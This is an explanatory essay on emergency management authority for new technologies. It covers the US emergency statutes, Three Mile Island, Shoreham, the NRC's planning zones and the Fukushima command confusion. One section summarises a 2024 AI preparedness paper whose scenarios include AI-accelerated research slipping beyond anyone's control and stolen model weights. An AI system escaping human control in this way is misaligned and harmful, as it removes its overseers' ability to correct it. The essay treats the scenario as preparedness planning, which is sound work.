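# Emergency planning for new technologies and who should hold authority in a technological crisis

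## What emergency management is and which powers a crisis calls for

Emergency management is the work of reducing, preparing for, responding to and recovering from disasters. A standing public agency usually leads this work. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) leads it nationally, and every state has its own emergency office. NEMA, the association of state emergency managers, says it deals with "all threats and hazards" in *Are You Ready?* (2023), its guide for elected officials. The guide lists technology, along with public health and agriculture, among the areas where disasters create policy problems for governments.

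Most emergency management practice developed around storms, floods and fires, which recur often enough for officials to learn from them. New technologies are harder to plan for. Governments had to prepare for reactor accidents and engineered organisms before anyone had much experience with either, and in 2025 and 2026 they began to plan for emergencies that AI might cause. Each time, they also had to decide who may order a plant, laboratory or company to stop operating, who may order an evacuation, and who may overrule those orders.

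### The four phases, and a fire at a warehouse

Emergency management is usually divided into four phases: mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. TechTarget, a trade publication, traces them to a guide that the National Governors Association released in 1979. In a fire at a warehouse full of solvents on the edge of a town, mitigation happened years earlier, when the building code required sprinklers and the planning board kept houses away from the site. Preparedness was the fire department's drills and the list of stored chemicals that the owner filed with local officials. Response is what the firefighters do during the fire and what the police do to clear nearby streets. Recovery is cleaning up the soil, bringing residents back and, ideally, improving the building code.

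The phases overlap, as the City of Irvine tells its residents, and FEMA has since rearranged them. FEMA's training page *Five Key Areas of Emergency Management* lists prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery, with preparedness as a continuous cycle of planning, running exercises and making corrections. In both schemes, much of the work comes before the event. FEMA's *Mitigation and the Emergency Management Cycle* calls mitigation the cornerstone of emergency management because without it disasters keep hitting the same people and property.

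The town has a single all-hazards plan whose common parts (warning, evacuation, shelter, medical care) serve in any disaster, with annexes for the few hazards that need something different. It has no special plan for solvent warehouses and probably doesn't need one. The all-hazards plan names a lead agency for each kind of event, so the fire department directs the response to a fire and the health department directs the response to an outbreak. At the scene, the services work under incident command. One incident commander sets the objectives, and everyone else, from every service, reports up one chain. If the fire crosses a county line, command may pass to a more senior officer or to a small joint command, but the reporting structure stays the same, so a crew from the next county can join without negotiating.

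Firefighters can respond to a spill of a solvent they have never encountered because the placard on the tank carries a number, and the Department of Transportation's emergency response guidebook lists the hazards for that number and the distance at which to keep people back. The guidebook records what others learned earlier, often from accidents.

### Incident, emergency, crisis

People use "incident", "emergency" and "crisis" loosely, and official usage varies, but the three words describe different situations. An incident is an event that needs a response, and local services can handle most incidents with their ordinary staff and powers. An emergency begins when those are not enough and somebody needs extra money, people or legal authority. A crisis is also confusing, because the people in charge face a serious threat with little time and do not know what is happening or disagree about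 whose decision it is.

An event's size does not determine which of the three it is. A hurricane can be an enormous emergency but not much of a crisis if the forecast is good and everyone knows their job, while a small leak of an unknown gas can be a crisis from the first minute. Accidents with new technologies tend to be more like the gas leak.

### Five decisions that people run together

A news report that "the government declared an emergency and shut the plant" combines several decisions that the law often assigns to different people.

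An emergency declaration is a formal finding by a mayor, governor or president that an emergency exists. It releases money or powers that were not available before. Directing the response is a separate job for the lead agency and the incident commander, who usually start well before any declaration and may never need one.

Compelling a private operator to act is a separate power, and for new technologies it is the difficult one. A fire chief can generally order people out of a burning warehouse and have the electricity cut off. But if the same company keeps the same solvents in the same kind of tank at a building two hundred miles away, closing that building before any fire takes a regulator with statutory power to act, or a court order. Somebody must also persuade people that a fire there is likely enough to justify the loss from closing it.

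Then someone has to inform the public. The operator has the facts but also a motive to play them down, and the official with the authority to speak often knows very little. Finally, someone has to end the measures. Someone other than the person who ordered them should be able to review them, such as a legislature that can cancel the declaration or a court that can find an order unlawful.

In the United States, the states hold much of the power over people's movements. According to Beauchesne's *Governor's Guide to Emergency Management* (1998), a governor may suspend state laws, call on the National Guard, seize personal property and direct evacuations in a declared emergency. The federal government largely provides support.

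### The American statutes

The US Constitution grants the president no express emergency powers. According to *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act, Stafford Act, and Public Health* (Elsea, Sykes and colleagues, 2020), Congress has instead provided emergency powers in provisions scattered across the federal code, many of which can be used only after an official makes a declaration under one of three laws. A fourth law, on international economic emergencies, builds on one of the three.

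The Stafford Act provides federal help in emergencies. Under its emergency provisions, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a governor must put the state's own emergency plan into effect and find that the situation is beyond what state and local governments can handle before asking the president for a declaration. The president can act without a request where the federal government has the primary responsibility, but this is rare. Good Authority's *Trump declared two different kinds of emergencies for covid-19* gives the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and the attack on the Pentagon in 2001 as examples. It counts 380 emergency declarations from 1974 through 2016, including 115 for winter storms and 108 for hurricanes.

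Federal disaster and emergency declarations have covered technological accidents before. Congressional Research Service (2021) lists a 1962 major disaster declaration for a chlorine barge accident in Louisiana and Mississippi, and emergency declarations in 1978 and 1980 for the evacuation of Love Canal, a toxic waste site in New York. Those came under an older law. In 1988 Congress narrowed the definition of a major disaster, the category that brings the most aid, but the definition of an emergency stayed broad. An emergency is any occasion on which the president determines that states need federal help to save lives or avert a catastrophe, and this definition does not exclude an accident with a new technology.

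A declaration lets the president direct any federal agency to use its existing authorities to support the state, coordinate relief, help with warnings and evacuations, and pay at least 75 percent of the eligible costs. It has no fixed expiry date. In practice, FEMA closes the incident, and aid ends when the approved work is finished. The emergency provisions contain no power to order a private company to stop what it is doing, so the president can direct an agency to do this only if the agency already has that power.

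Under the *National Emergencies Act* (1976), the U.S. president alone declares a national emergency and must name the statutes to be used. Elsea and colleagues count 117 sections of federal law that such a declaration may activate. Some are minor. *Emergency Powers*, an essay from the Brennan Center, mentions a waiver of highway weight limits for jet fuel shipments, but also laws under which a president could take over or shut down communications facilities. The Brennan Center is a legal policy institute that wants long emergencies to require Congress's approval. Congress never defined "national emergency". *Partisan Emergencies* (Glass, 2025) recounts that an early House draft contained a definition, which a Senate committee struck out as too broad.

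A national emergency can last for decades, although the law provides several ways to end it. It lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and before that the president can end it by proclamation or Congress by joint resolution. The 1976 law originally let Congress act without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes are unconstitutional. As Deeks and Eichensehr explain in *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*, Congress now effectively needs a veto-proof majority to end an emergency the president wants to keep. Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump declared in 2019 to fund a border wall, and both times Trump kept it in force with a veto. Glass counts 51 national emergencies in force in March 2025, the oldest dating from 1979.

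The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) affects private companies the most. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* then lets the president investigate, block, compel or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A willful violation can bring 20 years in prison. The powers generally end with the underlying emergency, although some blocks on foreign property can outlast it. Presidents use the law mostly for sanctions, and the required foreign element makes it poorly suited to an accident inside an American laboratory. Congress also exempted most imports and exports of informational materials in any format, which could matter for a product that consists of files.

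Courts review these powers, within limits. Glass finds that judges are willing to examine how a president uses emergency powers, but not whether an emergency exists. The Supreme Court's decision of February 20, 2026 fits that pattern. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs because a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The majority did not rest its decision on whether the trade deficit was an emergency. Deeks and Eichensehr, writing before the ruling, expected little substantial resistance from the courts in the near term, and on this point they were too pessimistic. But the ruling came more than a year after Trump announced the first of the tariffs on February 1, 2025, and the lower courts had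 paused their own rulings against them during the appeals.

A public health emergency is the narrowest of the four tools. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can declare one in response to a disease or disorder, or an event such as a bioterrorist attack. According to *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*, from the department's preparedness office (ASPR), the secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours, and the declaration lasts up to 90 days unless the secretary extends it. It allows grants, the use of reserve funds, temporary hiring, and waivers of paperwork and insurance rules, though some waivers also require a presidential declaration.

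Officials can use several of these laws at once, as MACPAC's *Federal emergency authorities* notes, and they did so for COVID-19. According to Lister and Halchin's *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the health secretary issued a declaration on January 31, 2020, the president issued declarations under both the National Emergencies Act and the Stafford Act on March 13, and dozens more followed in the months after.

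The emergency statutes make it much easier to declare an emergency and fund the response than to stop an operator. The power to shut down a nuclear reactor comes from ordinary licensing law and doesn't require an emergency declaration. If a technology has no licensing law, officials have to look for a similar power in the emergency statutes, where Congress mostly did not provide one.

### Why a new technology strains the system

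A flood plan can tie an evacuation to a height on a river gauge because people have watched that river for decades. This kind of trigger, the event or measurement that starts emergency action, is based on a record of past accidents, which a new technology doesn't have. Officials can still pick a threshold, and researchers have proposed several for AI, but they are guessing at which readings are dangerous.

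With a new technology, the operator's engineers are often the only people who understand the system, so the government has to ask the company how bad things are, even though it may be about to restrain that company. A fire chief, by contrast, can look up what a solvent does in a guidebook without depending on the warehouse owner. The emergency plan may also name no lead agency, because several departments are each responsible for only part of the hazard.

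Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, argue against waiting until the threat is clearer. They point out that counter-terrorism and pandemic planners routinely prepare for events whose nature and timing they cannot predict. They write plausible scenarios and ask how the US government would notice each one, what it could do and where it would fail. In the first of their three scenarios, a company uses its AI to speed up AI research until nobody can control the result. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights and someone later removes the safeguards against helping to make biological weapons.

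Although these threats are very different, Wasil and colleagues find many of the same gaps in preparedness for them. They divide preparedness into detection, escalation and response. On detection, company staff are among the first to see the warning signs in the first and third scenarios, but the executive order then in force required developers to report the results of formal safety tests, not worrying capabilities that staff noticed during ordinary work. On escalation, a junior official who receives a warning may not know whom to call, and a senior official may not see why faster AI research is a security matter. On response, officials can do little once the weights are out, so most of the effort has to come earlier.

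The remedies they propose would suit any of the three scenarios:

- regular government interviews with developers' staff, and inspectors inside the companies on the model of nuclear plants
- a hotline whose staff can recognize an AI emergency
- a dedicated preparedness office, with a clear division of duties among agencies
- written plans with triggers and contact details, and drills to test them

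This applies all-hazards reasoning to a new setting, and it seems right for the cheaper measures, since a phone list and a drill are worth having under almost any theory of what might go wrong. The paper also supports the worry about ownership. It names three organizations that could host the hotline alone, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and it notes that AI risks did not appear in FEMA's National Preparedness Report.

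The argument is weaker for the expensive measures. Wasil and colleagues hold that governments can invest in preparedness without affecting innovation, but this is hard to reconcile with their suggestions to install resident auditors and keep some models' weights in data centers cut off from the internet. To justify those measures, a government needs some idea of how likely the threat is, which scenarios can't provide. Planners can use scenarios to find gaps such as a missing phone number, but not to decide where to set a threshold.

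In the scenario of runaway AI research, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development of the model, secure its weights and convene experts within 48 hours. They do not identify a statute that would let an official order the halt. In their conclusion, they concede that the government may need this authority before the emergency starts.

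## Nuclear power in the United States: Three Mile Island and Shoreham

Before 1979, a company could get a license to run a nuclear power plant in the United States even if the surrounding state and county had no evacuation plan. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, required off-site planning only within a "low population zone", whose size the utility itself calculated. The zone covered the area where a very serious hypothetical accident would expose a person to at least 25,000 millirems of radiation, roughly two hundred years of natural background exposure. At Three Mile Island, a plant on a river island near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, the zone had a radius of two miles.

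*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission), says that Pennsylvania wanted emergency plans out to five miles from the plant. None of the communities within that distance had one, and the county plans did not cover evacuation in any detail. Federal agencies had worked on a national response plan since 1974 without finishing it, partly because they disagreed about who was responsible for what. The commission found that the NRC and its predecessor gave emergency planning a low priority because they trusted the reactors' safeguards and did not want to make the public worry about nuclear power.

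### The first morning

At 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds later, so nobody had to order a shutdown. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and needs a steady supply of cooling water. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, while a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. More than a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators, trained to fear overfilling the system, cut the flow back. A backup valve was not closed until 6:22. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water.

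The utility, Metropolitan Edison, declared the emergency. Two supervisors declared a site emergency shortly before 7:00. At 7:20 a monitor in the dome of the containment building read 8 rems per hour. Because the monitor was heavily shielded, the staff took this to mean about 800 rems per hour inside the building. Four minutes later the station manager, Gary Miller, declared a general emergency, the plant's term for an incident that could seriously harm the public.

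The decision was prompt and based on an instrument, but it led to little action outside the plant. The staff notified state authorities and sent out teams, who found very little radiation. When a Harrisburg radio station asked what a general emergency was, a company spokesman called it a "red-tape" matter, according to the station's news director. The first call to the NRC's regional office reached an answering service, and the office learned of the accident only when it opened at 7:45. The NRC told the White House at 9:15. At about the same time, the mayor of Harrisburg heard the news from a radio station in Boston.

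Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, oversaw the state's emergency preparedness. Relying on the utility, he told reporters that everything was under control, then learned that its headquarters was denying off-site radiation that other company officials had acknowledged. State officials trusted the utility less after that, but they had no better source of information. NRC inspectors reached the site at 10:05, yet the Kemeny Commission found that the agency took about two days to understand how badly the core was damaged. In hindsight, the case for evacuation was strongest on Wednesday morning, when the core was uncovered and nobody knew what it would do next, but officials outside the plant did not begin to argue seriously about evacuation until Friday.

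### The evacuation advice of March 30

Early that Friday, the plant's staff vented radioactive gas from a tank, and a helicopter measured 1,200 millirems per hour. According to Devanney's *The NRC at Three Mile Island*, NRC staff in Washington had just calculated that the venting would produce the same dose rate on the ground at the edge of the site, so they thought the reading confirmed their estimate. But the helicopter had taken it directly above the vent stack, before the gas had spread out. Devanney, a harsh critic of the agency, puts the true ground-level figure at least 100 times lower. The Kemeny Commission's account is less detailed but agrees that NRC officials misinterpreted a burst of radiation and recommended an evacuation based on partly wrong information.

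The recommendation then changed as officials passed it on. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a day-by-day account from a local watchdog group, senior NRC official Harold Denton told a colleague, Collins, to notify Pennsylvania that the agency's leaders favored an evacuation. Collins telephoned the head of the state's emergency management agency and, apparently choosing the distance on his own, recommended moving people as far as 10 miles downwind. Thomas Gerusky, who ran the state's Bureau of Radiation Protection, already knew about the 1,200 figure, and an NRC official at the plant reinforced his belief that nobody needed to leave. Gerusky could not reach the governor by telephone, so he went to the governor's office to object in person.

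The NRC could only recommend the evacuation. The decision belonged to Governor Richard Thornburgh, who had been in office for ten weeks, and he did not order it. He first advised people within 10 miles to stay indoors. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then suggested that pregnant women and young children leave, and at about 12:30 p.m. Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to go. His advice had no legal force and applied to a few thousand people, but many more left. The Kemeny Commission says only that a "substantial number" did, while later survey estimates put the total at about 144,000 people within 15 miles.

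Over the weekend the NRC made another mistake. Some of its officials concluded that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor would soon contain enough oxygen to explode. An employee of the reactor's manufacturer and some of the agency's own staff had correctly told them otherwise. The commissioners began drafting new evacuation advice. On Sunday, experts at national laboratories and two other reactor makers established that enough oxygen could not form. Meanwhile, local officials were hurriedly writing their first evacuation plans for the areas within 10 and 20 miles of the plant. Thornburgh lifted the advisory on April 9.

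President Carter never declared an emergency. The White House helped mostly by improving communications. Carter sent Denton to the plant as the single official source of information, with a direct line to Washington and the governor's office. The NRC's senior managers started to get a reliable picture only after that.

Gerusky and Hendrie disagreed partly because Gerusky relied on the radiation measured outside the plant, which was low, while Hendrie worried about what the damaged reactor might release later. Both approaches were defensible, and no plan specified which one the governor should follow. The largest dose anyone outside the plant received was about 70 millirems, and the Kemeny Commission expected no detectable cancers. It judged the main health effect to be severe but short-lived mental stress, and some of that stress came from the evacuation advice.

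After the accident, the NRC used its power over operators to keep the plant's first reactor shut through an ordinary licensing order. That reactor was undamaged and had been about to restart after refueling, but it stayed closed until 1985.

### Zones, classes and exercises

The Kemeny Commission wanted the government to stop using the low population zone in choosing reactor sites and planning for emergencies, and to put one federal agency in charge of emergency planning and response. The government partly adopted both recommendations. The NRC stopped basing emergency plans on the zone but kept it in the rules for choosing sites. In December 1979, Carter gave the lead in planning outside the plants to FEMA, which had been created on April 1, during the accident. The NRC kept control of licensing and made adequate emergency plans a condition of a license.

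Two much larger zones replaced the two-mile planning area. An NRC appeal board later explained that plans generally have to cover a zone of 10 miles, called the plume exposure pathway, and another of about 50 miles, called the ingestion pathway. In the inner zone the danger is the radioactive cloud itself, so planners prepare to evacuate or shelter people. In the outer zone they prepare mainly to keep contaminated milk, crops and water away from consumers.

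FEMA judges whether the state and local plans are adequate and reports to the NRC, which reviews the utility's own plan and makes the final decision. Both agencies use NUREG-0654, whose latest full revision is NRC and FEMA's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (2019). It gives criteria for meeting 16 planning standards on matters such as who is responsible for what, how to warn the public and how to measure a release. In 2002 guidance, FEMA told states, tribes and counties to write their plans using the same criteria as its reviewers.

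Every two years, each plant and the governments around it rehearse an accident while federal evaluators grade them. If the NRC finds that preparedness is inadequate and nobody fixes the problem within four months, it can order the reactor to shut down, even if the problem is the county's rather than the company's, such as too few buses for an evacuation.

The new system also standardized the terms that had caused confusion in 1979. Every plant uses four emergency classes, and its written emergency action levels specify the instrument readings or equipment failures that trigger each one. The table gives the dose thresholds in the usual industry scheme, though a plant can also reach each class in other ways.

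| Class | Meaning | Projected dose at the site boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be slipping, with no release that needs an off-site response | No dose set |
| Alert | Safety has substantially degraded, or may | More than 10 millirems |
| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or are likely to | More than 100 millirems |
| General emergency | Core damage is occurring or imminent and containment may fail | More than 1,000 millirems |

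The Three Mile Island accident might have rated only an alert based on its radiation doses alone. Under the current scheme, the state of the core would make it a more serious emergency regardless of readings outside the plant. The planners thus settled the argument between Gerusky and Hendrie by using both radiation doses and the state of the core as triggers.

### From a stack monitor to an evacuation order

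At a large nuclear plant, engineers calculate in advance which reading on the vent stack monitor would mean a dose of 1,000 millirems for someone at the site boundary. The utility writes that reading into its procedures as an action level. If the reading rises above that level and stays there, the shift manager, a utility employee, has 15 minutes to declare a general emergency and another 15 to notify the state and local authorities.

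The utility must also recommend what to do, typically to evacuate everyone within two miles and people up to five miles downwind. The state's radiation specialists check this recommendation against the weather, their own dose projections and readings from field teams. Federal guidance favors evacuation when people could otherwise receive 1,000 to 5,000 millirems over four days. The governor, or in some states a county official, then decides, and the counties sound the sirens and broadcast instructions. NRC staff follow events from their operations center and may tell the governor that the utility's advice is wrong, but they cannot order residents to leave. No court reviews the order before it takes effect.

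This procedure would make the misreading of March 30 harder to repeat, because the engineers have already converted the stack reading into a dose at the boundary. The company still makes the first decision and has reasons to avoid it, but this seems acceptable here because the action levels leave the shift manager little discretion, NRC inspectors work at the plant, and the agency can penalize a late declaration.

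### Shoreham

The new rules gave state and local governments a role in emergency planning that they could refuse. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) was finishing a reactor at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, New York. All the land in its 10-mile zone was in Suffolk County, so a single county controlled most of the police and local services an evacuation would need. The county had cooperated with the company for 12 years. In February 1983 its legislature resolved that no plan could protect residents in a serious accident, and that adopting one would mislead them into thinking they were safe. The legislature ended the county's planning, and the state, under Governor Mario Cuomo, supported the county.

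LILCO wrote its own plan, which gave its employees many of the roles that public officials would normally fill. It also argued that in a real accident, state and county officials would try to protect people whatever they had said beforehand, an argument known as "realism". The NRC's appeal board rejected this argument. In April 1986, an internal NRC paper proposed that the commissioners reverse the board, and they did later that year.

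In *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1985), as the Environmental Law Reporter summarizes it, a federal district court held that a county may refuse to take part in emergency planning, and an appeals court agreed in 1987 that federal law did not preempt the refusal. When FEMA scheduled an exercise for February 13, 1986, with federal employees playing the absent officials, Suffolk County made it a crime to simulate those roles. Three days before the exercise, however, a federal court held in *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986) that the Atomic Energy Act overrode the county's law.

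The NRC authorized low-power tests of the reactor while the evacuation dispute was still open, and the county and Governor Cuomo sued. LILCO had already run the tests by the time the appeals court decided *Cuomo v. NRC* (1987), so the court dismissed the challenge as moot without deciding whether the agency had acted lawfully.

The NRC then settled the issue for every plant with a 1987 rule that took effect on December 3. A utility's own plan could be enough for a license if it gave reasonable assurance that the public would be adequately protected. The agency called state and local participation "essential for maximum effectiveness", but concluded that Congress had not meant its absence to block a substantially completed plant. The rule included the realism presumption, which Levin Campbell, the chief judge of a federal appeals court in Boston, described as an assumption that officials would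 do their best in an actual emergency. The court upheld the rule in 1988. That September, *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (Podolak, Sanders and colleagues, 1988) set out the standards for plans written by utilities. In November, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12657, which directed FEMA to help utilities plan where state or local governments would not, and to step in during a real emergency if necessary.

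Shoreham closed even though LILCO had won nearly every federal argument that mattered to its license. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *All Dressed Up and No Place to Glow* recounts that the company agreed to hand the plant to a state agency for one dollar, and that the NRC issued the full operating license six weeks later. LILCO had spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on a reactor that never supplied electricity.

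Refusing to plan for emergencies could delay a nuclear plant, but closing one took other powers as well. Suffolk County's refusal was only part of what closed Shoreham. It delayed the plant for years while LILCO's debts grew. New York State also regulated the company's electricity rates, and in 1986 it created a public authority that could take the company over. Massachusetts likewise refused to plan for Seabrook, a plant in New Hampshire close to the Massachusetts border, but it had much less power over the plant's owners. The utility wrote a plan for the Massachusetts towns, and Seabrook began operating in 1990.

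Officials can also be unprepared for an emergency even if, as the realism presumption holds, they would do their best. The presumption is probably right about motives, since few governors would ignore a radioactive release to make a point. But Pennsylvania officials did their best in 1979 and still spent the most dangerous days of the accident without usable evacuation plans. LILCO, however, complained that the state and county were using emergency planning to block a finished plant that met federal safety requirements. The complaint is hard to dismiss because Suffolk offered no version of the plan that it would have accepted.

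### Smaller zones for new reactors

The rules that followed Three Mile Island were written for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. Developers now want to build much smaller ones, some with other coolants, and argue that these could not release enough radiation to justify a 10-mile zone. The NRC largely accepted this in *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023), a rule that offers an alternative to the 16 planning standards. Under this performance-based alternative, the operator must show in drills and exercises that its emergency organization works, but has more freedom in how to achieve this. The rule also covers new research reactors and plants that make medical isotopes, but excludes water-cooled reactors above 1,000 megawatts of thermal power, according to *NRC Provides Emergency Preparedness Flexibility for SMRs and Advanced Reactors*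 (2023), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

The biggest change is that the applicant sets the zone by calculating the area where an accident could give someone more than 1,000 millirems over four days and where people would need prompt, preplanned protection. If that area lies entirely within the site, the NRC requires no off-site radiological plan, and FEMA has none to review.

Supporters say that planning should match the hazard, and that a fixed 10-mile zone makes little sense for a reactor with a small fraction of the usual fuel. Jeff Baran, then an NRC commissioner, voted against the proposal in 2019. The main worry is that the calculation depends on the applicant's own analysis of a design with little or no operating history. The low population zone also depended on a utility's calculation, and during the Three Mile Island accident officials were soon discussing distances ten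 times larger. The new method is much stricter, because its dose limit is 25 times lower and applicants have to consider a range of accidents, but a frightened governor could still ask for an evacuation plan that nobody was required to write.

Evacuation also does harm, as it did to frail patients after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* describes a July 2025 notice in which the NRC said it would consider a rule to make protective actions in a general emergency likely to do more good than harm. This test is sound, and the events of March 30 support it. But it is at least as strong a reason to improve decisions inside a zone as to shrink the zone, because officials without a plan are more likely to move the wrong people.

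The NRC now proposes to extend the 2023 approach to large plants. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 required the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, and in July 2026 it proposed to make performance-based emergency planning available to all reactor types, with zones fitted to each design (NRC 2026). The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would also let companies build reactors in more populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The agency estimates that the whole package, most of which does not concern emergencies, would save it and the industry $1.86 billion.

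*NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the new emergency rules would be optional, that public comment would end on August 31, and that the final rule was expected in December. The proposal was still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) reported that the first major reactor rule completed under the order was one on reusing test data from government reactor projects. If the NRC adopts the emergency proposal and large plants shrink their zones, fewer counties will have to plan for a reactor accident. The counties dropped from the zones will also lose the leverage that Suffolk had, because the license will no longer depend on a plan that they could refuse to join.

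## Fukushima: the plant, the company and the prime minister

By 2011 Japan had a detailed plan for a nuclear accident, including much of what Pennsylvania had lacked in 1979. Parliament had passed the *Act on Special Measures Concerning Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* in 1999, after an uncontrolled chain reaction at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura. The version in force before the 2011 disaster, published by Japanese Law Translation, required the head of a plant to notify the government of events such as an abnormal radiation reading at the site boundary or the loss of all AC power for five minutes. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) then judged whether this was a nuclear emergency. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. If it was an emergency, METI's minister took a draft declaration and draft evacuation instructions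 to the prime minister, who had to issue them immediately.

The declaration put the prime minister in charge of a national headquarters, with power to instruct ministries, governors, mayors and the operator. The law made no exception for technical questions. The declaration had no expiry date and lasted until the prime minister, after hearing from the advisory Nuclear Safety Commission, found it no longer necessary.

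The planners expected officials near the plant to run much of the response. Every plant had a designated "off-site center" where national officials, the prefecture, the towns and the company would share information and agree on measures, according to *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations ("the Cabinet committee", which the Cabinet appointed in May 2011). The center for the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant was about 5 km away in Okuma. A vice-minister from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) would lead the local headquarters there, using powers that the prime minister could delegate. Local plans covered a zone of 8 to 10 km around the plant.

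### The first night

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the tsunami flooded the backup generators. Masao Yoshida, the site superintendent, sent the first notification at about 3:42. At 4:45 TEPCO reported that it might no longer be able to get water into two reactors, which met the legal standard for an emergency.

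Prime Minister Naoto Kan issued the declaration at 7:03 p.m. METI's minister, Banri Kaieda, had asked for it at about 5:42, but Kan wanted to know what state the reactors were in and what the law said. The officials could not answer many of his questions and had not brought the legal texts, and Kan then left for a scheduled meeting with other party leaders. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), published by Japan's parliament, the National Diet, found that Kan did not fully realize the declaration had to come first. TEPCO's later analysis found that fuel damage in Unit 1 began at about 6:50, before the declaration.

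Meanwhile, the off-site center had lost power and had no air filters to keep out radiation. Its staff also lacked the authority they were supposed to have. The Cabinet committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) states that NISA missed its chance to have Kan delegate powers to the local headquarters and did not correct this despite repeated requests. The local officials acted as if they had the powers. They later moved to the prefectural government's office, according to a Japanese government report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

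NISA could have followed events through TEPCO's videoconference system, which linked the plant, the company's head office and the off-site center. But hardly anyone in NISA's emergency room knew about the system, and NISA did not send staff to the head office to watch it. Staff at the crisis center in the basement of the prime minister's office were already busy with the earthquake and tsunami. The Cabinet committee reports that Kan found the center too noisy and moved to a smaller room with a few ministers and advisers, and later to the fifth floor. TEPCO sent four people to brief them, including a senior executive, Ichiro Takekuro. The company had expected the four to explain the situation and leave, but they became its main link to the government. They got most of their information by telephone.

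### Venting and the visit

Pressure was building inside Unit 1's containment vessel, and workers needed to vent it to keep it from failing, even though this would release radioactive gas. The prime minister's office, NISA and TEPCO agreed that venting was necessary, but hours passed without it and nobody told Kan why. Workers were trying to open the vent line by flashlight as radiation rose, and pages were missing from their manual.

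At about 2:00 a.m. on March 12, Kan told an aide to prepare a visit to the plant. Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, warned that the visit would attract political criticism. Kan believed he knew more about nuclear technology than his ministers and went himself. He left at 6:15 and met Yoshida at about 7:11. Work on the venting began after 9:00, and the venting itself took place at about 2:30 p.m., according to the Diet commission's timeline. An hour later, a hydrogen explosion wrecked the reactor building.

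The Diet commission complained that the visit took up the staff's time and confused the line of command. But Lukner and Sakaki (2013), in *Lessons From Fukushima*, compared the four main investigations and found none that blamed the visit for the delay in venting. The Cabinet committee's objection seems stronger. The person in charge of the whole national response to an earthquake, a tsunami and a reactor accident was away from the office for hours, when someone else could have gone.

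### The seawater

At 5:55 that evening, Kaieda ordered TEPCO to pump seawater into Unit 1. Shortly after 6:00, Kan asked whether seawater could cause "recriticality", a restart of the chain reaction. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, did not rule it out. NISA's deputy head and Takekuro were also in the room, and neither gave a proper answer. Kan told them to look into it further.

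Workers at the plant started pumping at 7:04. At about that time, Takekuro telephoned Yoshida and pressed him to stop because the prime minister's office was still considering the matter. TEPCO's head office decided it had to suspend the pumping. Yoshida continued anyway and called it a "test run".

Kan had the legal power to order the operator to stop, but according to the Cabinet committee he only asked for a review. Takekuro turned the prime minister's question into an instruction, and TEPCO's management adopted it without much thought. Yoshida was therefore disobeying the company but doing what Kaieda had ordered an hour earlier. (The Diet commission thought Kan did not know about Kaieda's order, while the Cabinet committee says Kaieda had just reported it.) The Cabinet committee also notes that TEPCO's emergency plan for the plant required the site superintendent to take necessary steps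 beyond his normal authority in an emergency.

A privately run investigation chaired by Koichi Kitazawa, a former head of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, praised Yoshida's courage but found it troubling that a plant manager had to ignore headquarters. That assessment seems right. Yoshida's decision was good because he understood the reactor better than the people telephoning him, but a plant manager who was wrong could just as easily have ignored a sound order.

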